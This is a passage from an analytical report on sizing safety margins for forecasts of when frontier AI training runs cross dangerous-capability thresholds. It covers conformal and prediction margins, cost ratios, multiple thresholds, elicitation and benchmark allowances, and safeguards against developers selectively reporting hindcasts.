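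The conformal rule requires at least as many past errors as the cost ratio, so a ratio of 19 requires 19 errors and a ratio of 400 requires 400. The worse a miss would be, the longer the record must be before the developer can justify proceeding without assuming a particular distribution.

The ratio is hard to estimate. In a hypothetical case, holding a run costs $50 million, a catastrophe costs $200 billion, and 1% of unnoticed crossings lead to a catastrophe. The expected cost of a miss is then $2 billion, which gives a ratio of 40 and a quantile of 97.6%. If 10% of crossings led to catastrophe, the ratio would be 400 and the quantile 99.75%. Companies have published little that would settle these figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of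 dollars of damage, but it finds no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend a different starting point. They want companies to set limits on the probability and severity of harm, use those limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. The same approach can supply an error level:

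allowed chance of a miss = allowed chance of harm / chance of harm after a miss

For example, if society accepts a 0.1% chance of a given catastrophe from one run, and 2% of unnoticed crossings would cause it, the allowed chance of an unnoticed crossing is 5%. Stricter limits quickly go beyond what any record of forecasts could support. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

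Both calculations involve value judgements. Koessler and colleagues list the trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty about each. A company that counts only its own losses will choose too low a level, because it bears most of the losses from a false alarm while most of the harm from a miss falls on the public. This supports their view that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

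### Several thresholds and repeated checks

The chance of at least one miss grows with the number of thresholds, as it does with the number of stages in a forecast. With a 95% margin for each of the four risks that the EU Code specifies, that chance could be as high as 20%, and it would be 19% if the errors were independent.

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed 5% equally among the four thresholds, which leaves 1.25% for each. In the ten-error example, the normal prediction margin then rises from 8.0 to 11.0 points, and the run no longer passes. The conformal rule would need 79 past errors for each threshold. Under the correct formula for several limited quantities, which Pal and Makai point out, a distribution-free 95/95 claim needs 153 cases for four quantities, compared with 59 for one.

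A developer can avoid most of this increase by treating each past run as one case. It first fixes a typical error size for each threshold, then divides each run's four errors by those sizes and keeps the largest result. With 19 past runs, the largest of the 19 results is a 95% limit for the next run's largest result. Multiplying that limit by each typical size gives four margins that all hold at once 95% of the time. This works however strongly the four errors are correlated, but it requires past runs tested against all four thresholds.

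Repeated forecasts during one run raise a similar problem. If a developer makes five forecasts and allows a 5% chance of a miss at each, the chance of at least one miss could reach 25%. In practice the misses will overlap heavily, because a model that is ahead of its forecast at one checkpoint is usually still ahead at the next. The developer can again size the margin from the largest error in each past run, measured at the same five points.

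Repeating the forecast causes more trouble if the developer stops as soon as it gets the answer it wants. Suppose a run that would cross the threshold has a 20% chance of passing on any one forecast. Three independent attempts give it a 49% chance of passing at least once. The developer should fix the number and timing of forecasts in advance, and count a later pass only if it is based on evidence the developer had already planned to collect.

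The limit on the chance of a miss also has to apply to a programme of runs as a whole. If ten independent runs each have just under a 5% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is about 40%.

### Allowances for what the record leaves out

Hindcast errors reflect only the kinds of forecast error that occurred in past runs. The developer has to add allowances for anything new, and three such allowances are likely to matter.

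METR (2024) measured the elicitation gains from post-training and better tools on 195 agent tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions. The rate rose to 38%, but this 8-point increase was not statistically significant.

An allowance of 8 points would still be too small for a 95% margin, because the measured gain from 30% to 38% is a central estimate. METR gives an uncertainty of 6 points either way for both figures. If those errors were independent, the one-sided 95% limit on the gain would be about 15 points. METR also notes that its tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities and that it could not fine-tune the model with full access to the weights, so the true gain could be larger. The measured gain is only 0.36 in log-odds, well below the 1.2 to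 3.8 in the four cases compared earlier.

In *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel express such gains as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. On the logistic curve above, METR's 8 points would be a factor of 1.2 and OpenAI's post-training a factor of 3.3. Expressing gains this way makes them comparable across benchmarks, but Eli and Joel describe their work as incomplete and partly guesswork.

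**Extrapolation beyond any hindcast.** If the developer's hindcasts extend to 100 times the pilot compute and the target run uses 1,000 times, the forecast error at the target will probably be larger than the past errors. The developer can measure how the spread of errors grows with the ratio of target to pilot compute and extend that trend. If the standard deviation were 2 points at ten times the compute and 3 points at 100 times, a straight line against the logarithm of compute would give 4 points at 1,000 times. But this trend is also an extrapolation, and it would miss a sharp transition between 100 and 1,000 times the pilot compute.

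A benchmark score may only partly track the dangerous ability, so the score at which a model becomes dangerous is uncertain. This uncertainty affects the decision just as uncertainty about the forecast does. The developer can estimate it by comparing benchmark scores with more direct evidence, such as studies of how much models help people with a task. Barnett and Thiergart argue that limits should be much more conservative than they would need to be if evaluations were reliable. Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold halfway to human expert level, especially for models whose weights the developer will publish. That threshold is a judgement and does not come from measured error, but it may be the best available where no one has measured how well the benchmark tracks the ability.

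*Safety Cases* (2024) describes another way to set a safety margin: testing models on easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails even these, the margin is the difference in difficulty between them and the real task. This avoids converting a general benchmark score into a level of danger, although someone still has to judge how much harder the real task is.

#### Adding allowances or combining variances

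Expected gains add directly to the central forecast, so if better tools are likely to raise the score by 4 points, the forecast should rise by 4. For independent random errors, the variances add, so the combined error is smaller than the sum of the individual errors. The table uses invented numbers, with the forecast error taken from the ten hindcasts.

| Source | Expected shift (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Separate 95% limit |
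|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Elicitation | 4 | 3 | 8.9 |
| Longer extrapolation | 0 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Imperfect benchmark | 0 | 3 | 4.9 |

If the four sources are independent and normal, the combined standard deviation is √(3.5² + 3² + 2² + 3²), or 5.9 points. The margin is then 5.5 + 1.645 × 5.9, or about 15 points. Adding the separate limits gives a margin of 24 points, which would be correct only if all four errors always rose and fell together. A model forecast at 40 fails with either margin, but one forecast at 30 would pass with the 15-point margin and fail with the 24-point margin.

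Independence is a strong assumption here. A model that turns out more capable than expected may also make better use of tools, so forecast errors and elicitation gains may well be positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined margin would rise to between 16 and 17 points. The developer should combine variances only when it has a reason to think the errors are unrelated, and add the limits when it does not know. It should also avoid counting elicitation gains twice. If the hindcasts compared forecasts with finished models under the best available elicitation, their errors already include past gains.

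### When to test during training instead

A forecast cannot support a decision at any reasonable margin if all the pilot runs score at the floor, if the developer has changed the training recipe, or if the allowances are guesses larger than the gap to the threshold. In these cases, the developer can start the run with safeguards in place and decide at planned points whether to continue.

Each decision then needs only a short forecast. Suppose a partly trained model scores 40 with a standard error of 2, and the developer expects 3 more points before the next test, give or take a standard deviation of 1. The one-sided 95% limit at the next test is:

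40 + 3 + 1.645 × √(2² + 1²) = 46.7

This is below the threshold of 50, so training can continue. A false alarm also does less harm, because the developer pauses the run instead of cancelling it, so under the cost formula the developer can use a higher quantile.

Tests should be closer together as the score approaches a steep part of the curve. METR's template suggests lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, among other trigger points. On the steep logistic curve, a doubling raises a score from 2% to 6%, but it raises a score from 40% to 69%. A developer at 40% would reach the threshold after increasing compute by only 26%, even with no test noise.

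A partly trained model lacks the post-training that the finished model will receive, though brief fine-tuning at each test reduces this problem. A developer whose framework requires protections before training starts still needs an early forecast to decide which protections to build.

### Objections to error-based margins

Few developers have even ten independent hindcasts. Suppose the ten errors in the example came from five target runs with two benchmarks each, paired in the order listed. Keeping the larger error from each pair leaves −2, 0, 1, 4 and 8. For the worse of the two benchmarks, the 95% prediction margin is 11.3 points and the 95/95 margin is 18.6 points, so the run fails with either margin.

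This is a serious limitation, but the rule makes it explicit. A developer with ten independent cases can claim about 91% coverage from its largest error, and cannot claim more without further assumptions. Companies could pool their hindcasts through a regulator or trusted third party, although errors from different companies may differ more than errors from a single company.

Critics could also object that margins sized from measured error would forbid almost every large run. With a margin of 24 points and a threshold of 50, only models forecast below 26 would pass. Even in the simpler example, the tolerance margin stops a run with an estimated 2% chance of crossing the threshold, so about 98% of such holds would be false alarms. If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary hold, proceeding would have the lower expected loss.

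A developer can use the prediction margin for a single decision, since it matches the cost calculation, and keep the tolerance margin for a standing policy. A failed check can lead to stronger safeguards, more hindcasts or tests during training instead of ending the project. A wide margin also gives the developer a reason to forecast better, because halving the spread of past errors nearly halves the part of the margin that comes from that spread. If a wide margin still blocks a run and no safeguard is adequate, objecting to the margin amounts to arguing that the developer should accept a higher chance of a miss. That position is legitimate, but the developer should defend it openly as a choice about risk.

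A developer can also pick hindcasts that make its method look more accurate. Dropping the single error of 8 from the example cuts the prediction margin from 8.0 to 5.9 points. The 95/95 margin falls from 11.3 to 8.8, which turns a failure into a pass. The developer might justify the omission with a reason that sounds plausible, such as the run's unusual data mixture.

Recording the method in advance makes this much harder. Howe did this and reported the failures. One method had appeared to warn of a new ability 34,200 training steps ahead, but in a pre-registered test it raised false alarms on new runs where the ability never appeared. Howe also found that alarm thresholds fitted in one domain did not work in another, so even an honest record may not transfer to a new type of training.

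Someone outside the company also has to check the full log, including the forecasts that went wrong. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes a similar problem in finance, where banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Under the current Basel rules, a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes basing AI safety buffers on compute, hours of adversarial testing and the stability of a model's behaviour, rather than on forecast errors. The proposal also includes standard scoring tables, disclosure of both the internal and the standard figures, and outside audits.

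The same protections would suit an error-based margin. If a regulator's standard method gave 11.3 points from all ten hindcasts, a 72.5% floor would be 8.2 points, and a company that claimed 5.9 would have to use 8.2. The floor reduces the benefit of selective reporting but doesn't remove it, because this run still passes with a margin of 8.2 points. The 72.5% figure comes from banking and has no special justification for AI.

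The last objection is that a calculated margin looks more reliable than it is. Mehta acknowledges a version of this criticism, that ratios and buffers borrowed from finance could give false assurance because the conditions that make them work in banking are missing. With only ten forecast errors, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation is 2.3 to 6.2 points, so the decimal in "8.0 points" has little meaning. The allowances for elicitation and imperfect benchmarks are often even less certain.

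Developers can reduce the false precision by reporting the number of independent cases, the method and the range of margins that different methods give. In the example, they could report "8 to 11 points, from ten hindcasts, with no distribution-free limit at 95%". Mehta responds to the criticism by treating the buffers as measurements that later exercises can calibrate or disprove. A margin from forecast errors is easier to disprove than a general judgement. If a 95% margin were correct, the probability of three or more exceedances in its first ten independent uses would be only about 1%. A developer that saw that many would have strong evidence that its margin was too small, but ten independent uses could take years at the current pace of large training runs.
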